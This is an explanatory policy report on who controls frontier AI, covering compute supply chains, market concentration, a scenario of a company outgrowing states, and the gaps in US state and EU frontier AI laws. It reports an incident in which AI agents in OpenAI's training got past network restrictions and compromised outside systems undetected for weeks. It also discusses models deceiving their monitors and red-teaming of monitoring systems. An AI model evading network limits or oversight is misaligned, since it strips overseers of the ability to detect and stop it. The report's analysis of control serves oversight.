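# Who controls the most capable AI systems: policy tools beyond deployment rules

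## Who builds the most capable AI systems, and what controlling them means

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. The best known of these frontier developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Meta; and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Chinese firms such as DeepSeek compete with them. Concentration means that few organisations can build frontier models or decide how people use them.

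Most AI law deals with what a developer does once it has a model to offer. A deployment rule imposes duties when a company releases a model or sells access to it. A transparency rule requires the company to publish or report information, such as its safety policy or a serious incident. Some of these rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Deployment and transparency rules largely leave open who may train a frontier model and what a developer may do with one inside the company before release (internal use). Governments have other tools, including export licences, conditions on their own purchases, chip restrictions, competition law, publicly funded computers, ownership rules and treaties. How much governments can achieve with these tools depends on whom the developers rely on and why there are so few developers.

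### From lithography machines to chatbots

An AI model is software, but it depends on a long physical supply chain in which some steps have only one serious supplier.

The supply chain starts with the machines that make chips. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light, and the newest generations of chips need extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells machines that use it, according to *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a supply chain survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Nikon and Canon, the other large lithography firms, have not managed to bring the technology to market. ASML sold 300 new lithography systems of all kinds in 2025 and reported sales of €32.7 billion.

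Chip design comes next. Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once, and Nvidia's share of GPUs for AI is above 80 per cent, according to the OECD survey. Part of Nvidia's advantage is CUDA, the software programmers use to run AI work on its chips, because customers who switch suppliers also have to change their code and habits. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design their own chips but have mostly offered them only through their own cloud services. Cadence, Synopsys and Arm together hold more than 60 per cent of the market for chip-design software.

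Nvidia owns no factories and sends its designs to a contract manufacturer, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). According to figures from the market researcher TrendForce, reported in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), TSMC took a record 72.5 per cent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9 per cent for Samsung and 5.4 per cent for China's SMIC. That market includes chips for phones and televisions. TSMC's position is even stronger in AI chips, and its leadership claimed in 2024 that 99 per cent of the world's AI accelerators used its technology. AI systems also need many memory chips, which come mainly from Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung.

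The finished chips go into data centres, where they supply computing power, known as compute. Most organisations rent it from cloud companies. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26 per cent of the cloud market, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent, according to Synergy Research figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Only about a third of that market is AI-specific, so ownership of AI chips may be a better measure, and it suggests tighter concentration. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its data do not cover every owner, so the true share could differ.

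Model developers are the next stage, and several own almost none of the hardware they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI based its figures on disclosures of electrical power, financial filings and its own study of data centres. The figures are in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power, and cover research, training and running models for customers.

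| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (thousands of H100 equivalents, median estimate) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 |

The ranges overlap so much that the order of the first two is close to a guess. Google and Meta own far more machines than these figures cover, but outsiders cannot see how they divide them between their AI laboratories and other uses. Some AI developers are also starting to supply computing capacity as well as use it. SpaceX now rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, both competitors of its own AI arm, and ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) reports that SpaceX/xAI and Anthropic have entered the world's ten largest cloud suppliers,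 with shares of 3 and 2 per cent.

Applications come last. They include chatbots, coding assistants, and tools for banks and hospitals. Thousands of firms can make them because they build on somebody else's model. Even so, a single product can take most of a niche. ChatGPT had about 60 per cent of the chatbot market in 2024, according to Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

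### Why so few firms reach the frontier

Large firms build the most capable AI systems mainly because a developer must pay for research and training before it has anything to sell. After that, each additional answer from the model costs little. A firm with many customers can spread the early expense across them, which a small firm cannot do. The economists Korinek and Vipra set out this argument in late 2024, and Korinek summarised it in *Neural Network Effects* for the Institute for New Economic Thinking. At that time, a single training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the compute used for frontier models had grown about fourfold a year for fifteen years. Large firms also benefit because one model can serve many trades, from copy-editing to diagnosis.

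Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Much of that goes to running models for customers, which took around half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A newcomer therefore has to pay for many trials and failures as well as the successful run, so entering the field costs more than the price of any single model suggests.

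Developers also need chips. In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, an assessment for a European think tank, Küsters and Kullas (2026) still rank compute as the most significant bottleneck. The companies that already own most of it are also the best able to buy more. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI projects that capital spending by the largest cloud companies will reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. A startup can rent compute instead, but its provider may also be its competitor, as Google is to Anthropic.

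Building a frontier model takes skilled people and data as well as money. Few people have the skill, and the leading firms employ many of them. Good training text on the public internet is running short, so companies with private data from search, email or social media gain an edge. Gambacorta and Shreeti note, however, that extra data may bring diminishing returns.

Matching recent frontier models seems to be getting cheaper, even as building new ones gets more expensive. DeepSeek reportedly trained a strong model for much less than OpenAI had spent on GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by only about four months since January 2026. How crowded the industry looks therefore depends a good deal on how capable a developer's models must be for it to count.

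### Eight developers, and still one decision each

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief of June 2026, uses a measure called the AI Economic Frontier, which is the highest model performance available at a given price. Each month's frontier is a curve formed by the cheapest language model on sale at each level of quality on a set of common benchmarks. Over three years, the number of developers with a model on the curve rose from 2 to 8. Few models stay on it for more than a few months before a better or cheaper one replaces them. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026.

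These are signs of hard competition. But a company can reach the curve with a cheap model of middling quality, so the count of eight is not the number of firms that can build the most capable systems. Other counts also depend on their definitions. The OECD found 47 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. According to Korinek, 14 companies had passed the level of the original GPT-4 by October 2024, but that was a fixed bar set in March 2023, and the leaders had gone well beyond it.

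The same OECD brief describes the market as "highly oligopolistic", with most leading models coming from the United States or China. It warns that scarce inputs, early leads and ownership across several stages of the supply chain could still allow a few firms to dominate. This is consistent with the falling prices, because firms in an oligopoly can compete fiercely, which benefits customers.

Competition does not give anyone outside a company a say in what the company trains. With eight rivals, each company's executives can start a training run without asking the other seven. A customer who dislikes one developer's prices can switch to another, but someone who thinks a developer's next training run is dangerous has no similar remedy. Rivalry may make this problem worse, since a company that pauses alone can fall behind.

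It helps, then, to keep apart three kinds of power that debates about "Big AI" tend to run together.

A firm has market power when it can charge more than a competitive market would allow, favour its own products, or decide which customers get the best model and when. The OECD worries mostly about this kind of power, and competition authorities have long experience with it.

Decision power is the authority to start or stop training a model, to use it internally, and to release or withhold it. Developers hold most of this power today. Cloud companies have some in a crude sense, because they could physically cut off a customer, though their contracts may forbid it.

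Political power is what a company, or a government that controls one, could do to everyone else if it had a large lead in capability. It doesn't require market power. A developer that never sold its best model would have no share of any market for it, but might still be the most powerful organisation in the world. Whether to take this possibility seriously depends on an argument about speed.

### How a company might outgrow the state

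In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) observes that police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Similarly, as AI gets better at finding flaws in software, manipulating markets or guiding drones, armies and the people who defend against such threats will need AI of comparable strength. For now, this need doesn't make anyone dependent on one supplier, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years and their products are close substitutes.

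Cotra's argument depends on what happens to that lead of a few months if AI begins to do most of the work of AI research. Each system would then help to build a better successor, a process usually called recursive self-improvement. If a follower is always *L* months behind the leader, the gap in capability between them is roughly *L* times the current rate of progress. If research speeds up tenfold, a three-month lead equals thirty months of progress at the old pace, even though the follower has sped up too and is still only three months behind. (These numbers are only an illustration; Cotra gives none.) A modest lead could therefore grow until no rival or government could defend against the leader except by using the leader's own AI.

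According to Cotra, the company might sell the state a system trained to serve the company's values or follow its chief executive's orders, so the state would not control its own tools. Or the company might keep the system for internal use and have a vast artificial workforce develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

The argument holds only if four things are true. The feedback has to be fast, and Cotra herself says the outcome depends heavily on this. The leader has to have its lead of a few months at the right moment, without rivals stealing, copying or buying the system in time. It has to have exclusive control of the system, through secrecy or hidden loyalties. And the state has to not intervene. A commenter on the essay, writing as Linch, thinks governments are much more likely to partly or wholly nationalise the companies first, and adds that this would also concentrate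 power.

The first of these assumptions is the least far-fetched. Economists who don't focus on catastrophe describe the same loop. Korinek and Vipra call it an "intelligence feedback loop" that could let a leading laboratory pull far ahead, and the OECD lists self-improving AI among the market features that may make leadership durable. The supply of chips could limit this loop. Most of the world's AI compute probably lies outside the frontier laboratories for now, but Epoch AI points out that if the top developers come to use a much larger share, their growth could slow because it will depend on how fast the world can make more. If a company rents its compute, its providers might also notice what it is doing, or object. That check is weaker for Google, which according to Epoch AI held more AI compute than anyone else at the end of 2025, mainly on chips it designed itself.

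The OECD's finding that leaders keep their place for only months does not refute Cotra's claim, because it describes a period in which people still did most of the research, and her claim is about what comes after. No one can yet test her claim directly, and it is best read as a conditional. If the feedback is fast, a lead that looks harmless today stops being harmless, and the dangerous stage may come before any release.

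That last point shapes Cotra's remedies. She thinks the obvious one, keeping several companies level with one another, would be hard to engineer, and a tight race leaves developers less time to make their systems safe. She is more interested in two legal duties. Companies would have to offer for sale any model they use internally, and train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them to do otherwise. A third party would need to verify compliance with either duty.

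### What it takes to say no

A third party that can verify does not necessarily have control. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) offers a usable definition of control. Identifiable people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, stop the system and reverse the decision while there is still time to change the outcome. They must also have something to lose if they fail to act. Under this definition, the ability to warn, audit or publish a report is not enough.

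The preprint distinguishes technical control, which concerns whether anyone can monitor and halt a system, from institutional control, which concerns whether someone has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. An off switch provides technical control, but institutional control is missing if the engineer beside it lacks permission to press it or does not know that anything is wrong. The preprint describes how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got past network restrictions between May and July 2026 and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp what it meant until an audit in July. OpenAI had the right to stop its own agents throughout this period, so the failure was in detection, the first element of control.

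Reversing a decision can also fail. A developer that publishes an open-weight model cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded, so control over this kind of decision has to come before the developer acts.

Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop are held by different parties, with no structure to connect them. Companies build and decide, outside evaluators can look and warn, and governments can regulate, but only within their borders. This is a diagnosis by four authors rather than an experimental result, and one could object that the standard is demanding, since few regulators in any industry could meet it on all four elements. The definition is still useful for identifying which elements a given law or contract supplies and which it merely assumes. It is less useful on the number of companies, because a world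 with a single frontier developer could satisfy it if the right people could overrule that developer.

Three questions, then, can be put to any tool that promises to restrain the frontier developers:

1. **Who can stop the training or internal use of a system?** The answer should name a person or body and the source of its authority, and it should say whether anyone has used that authority. A power to block a release does not count, since on Cotra's account the danger may come earlier.
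2. **Does the tool change how many firms can work at the frontier?** It may admit newcomers, drive out those who cannot afford to comply, or leave the number as it was. More firms would mean less market power. Whether they would also mean more safety is in dispute, given Cotra's worry about tight races.
3. **Who checks whoever holds the power?** A court, a legislature, an independent evaluator or a foreign government might do it. The question applies to states as much as to companies: an official who can halt a training run could use that power to prevent a disaster, but also to punish a critic or to obtain a model on terms that the developer had refused.

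## What deployment and transparency laws require, and what they leave alone

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have laws for developers of frontier models. California acted first among the states when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York and Illinois then borrowed most of its wording. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, derives from product safety law. None of these laws lets an official stop a company from training a model or order it to stop using one in-house. They mostly require developers to document information and disclose it, so their effect depends largely on which developers must report, what they must report, and who can read it.

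### Two thresholds

In all three states, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP). The total includes later fine-tuning, according to the text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips working at 40 per cent of their rated speed would need about a month to perform that many operations. Only a handful of models exceed the threshold so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's briefing, cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

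The other threshold is revenue. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a laboratory inside a giant technology group is "large" even if its own sales are small.

A threshold set at a fixed number of operations will become outdated if research makes training more efficient, because a developer can then build a stronger model using less computation than the threshold. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

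### What a large developer owes in California

SB 53 mainly requires a developer to write, publish and follow a safety policy, which the act calls a frontier AI framework. The policy must describe how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. It must also cover how the developer protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and how it makes sure internally that staff follow the policy.

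SB 53 sets no limit on acceptable risk, so two companies could publish very different policies and both comply. But a company that violates its own published policy breaks the law, so its voluntary promises are enforceable for as long as they stay in the policy. The company may change the policy at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Under SB 53, the policy must address "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity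 of the federal government, so SB 53 does little to address concerns about what a government might do with a frontier model.

SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a report when they deploy a new model. The report must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model only when it makes the model available to a third party.

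The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. If OpenAI spends the $50 billion on compute that Epoch AI reports for 2026, $1 million would equal a little over ten minutes of that spending.

### What SB 53 requires on internal use

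SB 53 covers some of what happens before release. A large developer's policy must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively in-house. Every three months, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

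The act requires a company to summarise "any" assessments it makes of its internal models, but doesn't specify how often it must make them, by what method, or against what standard. If the company's own policy promises few assessments, there will be little to summarise. The company can also choose another "reasonable" schedule instead of the three-month one by informing the office in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law.

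Incident reporting also has gaps. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of a frontier model's weights or a loss of control over a model qualifies only if it results in death or injury. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

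Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions and compromised outside systems. Damage to computers well short of $1 billion would be reportable only under the deception category, and it isn't obvious that getting past a network filter is deception. Engineers saw odd traffic in May but didn't understand what it meant until July. California's 15-day reporting period runs from discovery, so it is unclear which month it would start in. Because incident reports are confidential, the public can't look up whether a company has filed one.

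### New York adds a register, Illinois adds an auditor

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and a rewritten one in March 2026. According to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, maximum fines fell from $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million as the bill was revised, and developers no longer have to publish their safety plans before releasing a model. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, does not include that ban.

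The rest of the law mostly matches California's, including the framework and the quarterly summaries on internal use. But a developer that wants a different schedule needs the state's agreement, and it must report incidents within 72 hours. The 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a firm that fails to recognize what its own evidence shows is in a weaker position than it would be under California's rule.

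New York also has a provision that resembles a licence to train. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. A privately held developer's statement must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of the company or did so in the previous five years. An office in the Department of Financial Services will run the register, and the developers will pay its costs.

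It is a register rather than a licence, because the act gives the office no grounds for refusing a company that files and pays. A company that trains a model without filing faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Unlike California's agency, however, the office has a general power to make rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), another law firm's briefing, notes that the same department has been a leader in regulating cybersecurity for almost a decade. The office could require more reporting over time, but nothing in its rule-making clause suggests that it could forbid a training run.

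Illinois went further with Senate Bill 315, the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The act takes effect in January 2027, when it begins requiring a disclosure statement much like New York's. Starting in January 2028, developers must also have a framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The deadlines for reporting incidents and the fines follow New York's.

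Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's framework and reporting duties and assesses its internal controls. The auditor gets access to all material reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted documents. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

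The audit improves detection because the auditor can compare what a company promised about internal use with what it did. But the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, and a weak framework is easy to follow. If the developer did not follow it, the auditor records that and recommends improvements. The attorney general may also sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation, but the model keeps running.

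The federal government may still undo all three state laws. President Trump issued an executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and in a later policy framework he asked Congress to override state laws that regulate AI development, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. Each of the three laws allows a developer to meet certain duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard, though Illinois accepts one only if it includes independent audits.

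### California's voluntary verifiers

Illinois requires audits but sets no qualifications for auditors beyond "demonstrated competence". Two California laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 try to create a supply of trustworthy auditors, but neither requires frontier developers to use one.

California's Senate Bill 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. The agency must consider the auditors' competence and their independence from the companies they assess, and must write procedures for suspending those that fall short. The final text, available on a bill-tracking site in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to hire such an auditor or undergo an audit to develop or operate a model. The bill's sponsor,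 Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. An earlier draft, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have set up a state commission to write the audit standards.

Its companion, Assembly Bill 1405, became law the same day (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

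The two laws might matter most outside California. A developer that needs an auditor for Illinois in 2028 could choose one with California's designation, which would be good evidence that the auditor was competent. SB 813 also makes an audit under a recognised standard relevant, though not decisive, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, and a developer may want an audit for that reason alone.

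### The European rules begin at the market

The EU's AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Its duties fall on the "provider" that places a model on the EU market, which means first supplying it there in the course of business, whether for payment or free. Offering online access counts, and there is no revenue threshold. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to the firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.

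Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how to meet these duties. Meta declined to sign it, so it must show compliance another way.

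Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) observes that Californians can read a developer's report on its website, whereas the comparable EU disclosures go to regulators. The European regulator can do much more with what it receives. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the chapter. It can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model. It can then request that the provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that refuses. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel or change a fine. Models that were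 on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Recall is the strongest power in any of these laws, but it only covers supplying a model to customers. The European Commission could withdraw a model from customers in Europe, and its developer could still keep using it in San Francisco.

Product law usually applies only once a product goes on sale, so a factory may build whatever prototype it likes. This is sensible for a toaster, because an unsold prototype can hurt only the people in the workshop. The reasoning is weaker for an AI model that can write software, act on networks and help design its successor before it has any customers.

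The Act's definition of a general-purpose model expressly excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Using a model to build the next one appears to be research and development. The Act's preamble makes this slightly less clear. It exempts models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to serving others and don't affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A regulator could cite that addition, but a preamble only guides interpretation, and the duties fall on someone who places a model on the market.

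Developers that sign the Code of Practice must describe in their model reports how they have used a model before its release, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The Commission receives this account only for models headed to market, so it gets no such account of models that developers use internally and never put on sale.

| Law | Who owes the main duties | Duties on internal use | Maximum penalty | Power over a model |
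|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million revenue | Published policy; confidential summaries, normally every three months | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same | Same, plus a filing before development in the state | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | Same | Same as New York, plus an annual audit | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
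| California SB 813 | Auditors that seek designation | None | Loss of designation | None |
| EU AI Act | Providers on the EU market; heavier duties over 10²⁵ FLOP | Under the Code, an account of past internal use | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Restriction, withdrawal or recall from the market |

### What outsiders still cannot see

A regulator that receives every document these laws require might still not know what a company's internal models are doing. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code specifies what information about internal use a developer has to give. They propose a list of what to disclose, which also shows what the current rules leave out.

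On capabilities, they want to know how the internal models relate to the public ones, and what share of the company's computing for running models goes to the internal ones. On usage, they ask how long the models work without human steering (seconds, hours or days) and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They also ask which uses the company forbids, roughly how many employees have access, and whether staff have tried to make a model fool its monitors. A summary of a risk assessment could leave out all of these facts and still comply with SB 53.

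The share of computing that a developer uses for its own research is perhaps the most telling item for concentration. If a developer moves a large part of its machines from customers to internal research, that is an early sign that AI has begun to do AI research, which is the condition Cotra's argument about runaway leads depends on. The paper notes that publishing this figure could backfire, because rivals who saw the shift might speed up their own internal programmes. It recommends high-level or redacted summaries for the public and fuller detail for regulators and trusted evaluators. It also recommends updating benchmark scores after each major internal model update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

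Confidential detail only helps if the recipient understands it, and in California the recipient is an agency that usually deals with earthquakes and wildfires. Charnock and colleagues have not tested their proposed list, so they can't show that it would have changed any decision. But one case they cite suggests that direct access to a company's systems reveals more than written disclosures do. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which no summary would have listed because the company did not know about them.

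### A model that never leaves the building

Suppose a company trains a model in 2028 with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, decides never to release it, and uses it to design its next model. The company earns $2 billion a year from older products and does some of the work in California, New York and Illinois. Suppose also that Congress has not overridden the state laws.

Under California law, the company becomes a frontier developer when it starts the training run, which it can do without permission. By then it must have published a policy that covers internal use, and it must follow that policy. Once the model is in use internally, the company must send the state a confidential summary of any risk assessment it makes. It doesn't have to publish a report on the model, because it hasn't deployed it. People outside the company may never learn that the model exists, unless they can infer it from the published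 policy.

New York requires the company to file its disclosure statement, including the list of owners, before development begins in the state. Illinois requires the same, and the company's annual auditor there should examine how it applied its internal-use policy to the hidden model. That auditor may be the only outsider who can examine this properly. SB 813 adds no obligations unless the company opts in. The AI Act, on its most natural reading, places no obligations on the company for this model.

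If the model deceives the company's monitors in a sufficiently alarming way, the company must report it to the three states within days. The states can pass the report on and sue if the company hid the incident, but these acts don't let them order the company to switch the model off.

The laws impose the fewest duties on the company that fits Cotra's scenario best, one that skips the market altogether. If the company had rich investors but no products, as is natural for a laboratory that doesn't plan to release anything, it would have no revenue instead of $2 billion. It would then no longer be "large", so it would not need the framework, internal-use summaries, disclosure statements or audits. It would still have to report critical incidents and avoid misleading anyone about catastrophic risk, but the main penalty clause in each state applies only to large developers.

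Whether the state laws apply also depends on location. Crowell & Moring argue that these laws reach practically every major frontier developer in the world, because they apply wherever users can access the models. But a hidden model has no users, and New York's act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. The act would therefore not cover a hidden model that a company kept entirely in Texas.

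### Can disclosure discipline a powerful company?

Defenders of transparency rules argue that information lets other people act, not that officials will stop anything. According to SB 53's findings, transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". Courts, investors, employees and customers are the obvious candidates to act on the information, but some are better placed to do so than others.

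Under these laws, a developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its own policy. But good-faith mistakes are exempt, and only an attorney general can sue for the penalties. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. All three acts leave other legal remedies intact, so an investor or an injured person might still use a false safety report as evidence in an ordinary fraud or negligence case. These remedies all come after the event, and no damages could repair the worst events the legislators list.

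Customers and investors mostly see what a company publishes, and the laws keep the internal-use summaries out of public view. A bank that dislikes a new model's safety report can buy from another company, but it can't boycott a model that isn't for sale. Investors have more influence, but they may well see evidence of rapid internal progress as good news.

Employees are best placed to report on internal use because they can see it for themselves. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the authorities or to certain colleagues. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would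 have acted the same way anyway. A court can quickly issue an injunction to protect the employee's position, but the injunction does not halt the project.

However, the whistleblower protection covers only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on the training team may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that late amendments removed contractors from coverage. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's act has none, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

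Disclosure can restrain a developer that has a reputation to protect and products to sell. It has the least effect on a company that has stopped caring about customers because its best model is worth more used internally than sold, which is the case that matters most for decision power.

### Do the rules protect the giants?

A different complaint is that regulation makes concentration worse, because large firms can afford lawyers, auditors and evaluation teams, while each new duty discourages startups. On this view, incumbents may welcome rules that appear to burden them. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. He also blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging startups. Anthropic had publicly supported SB 53.

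The state frontier laws reserve their heavier requirements for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. A smaller frontier developer must provide a short report when it releases a model, with items such as its website, the release date and the languages supported. It must also report critical incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk. The laws do not apply to firms that train nothing above 10²⁶ FLOP, which include nearly every startup, since most build on someone else's model.

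A safety policy and an annual audit cost little compared with a frontier training run, so they are unlikely to decide whether a firm enters the field. The need for chips and capital is a far greater barrier to newcomers than anything in SB 53.

Sacks's objection has some merit, though. Duties begin abruptly when a challenger's revenue passes $500 million, about when it starts to threaten the leaders. New York and Illinois divide the cost of their oversight among the large developers, and as long as there are only a few, the smallest could find its share noticeable. Complying with several states' slightly different deadlines also costs more than complying with one national rule. The objection is strongest against the EU, where some duties apply to general-purpose models far below the frontier and no revenue threshold protects newcomers, although the Act does call for simpler ways for small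 companies to comply.

The revenue threshold that protects startups also exempts a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. Lawmakers could close that gap by basing the threshold on a developer's spending on compute instead of its revenue, which would cover such a laboratory and still exempt ordinary startups.

These laws probably do little to raise or lower the number of firms at the frontier, which some critics see as the main problem. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary but leave untouched the markets those companies depend on, such as cloud computing, data and search, which became concentrated long before chatbots. The laws' definitions support this argument. Under New York's act, a company that only hosts other developers' models is not a frontier developer, so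 a cloud provider could rent computing power to much of the industry without having to file anything with the new office.

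## From voluntary promises to a legal power to stop training

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several frontier developers began asking for limits on their own industry. Their proposals range from a voluntary pledge at the White House to a federal power to halt a training run. None of the state laws includes a power to halt training. The proposals differ most in who would decide, what evidence they would use, and what would happen to a company that refused.

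### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

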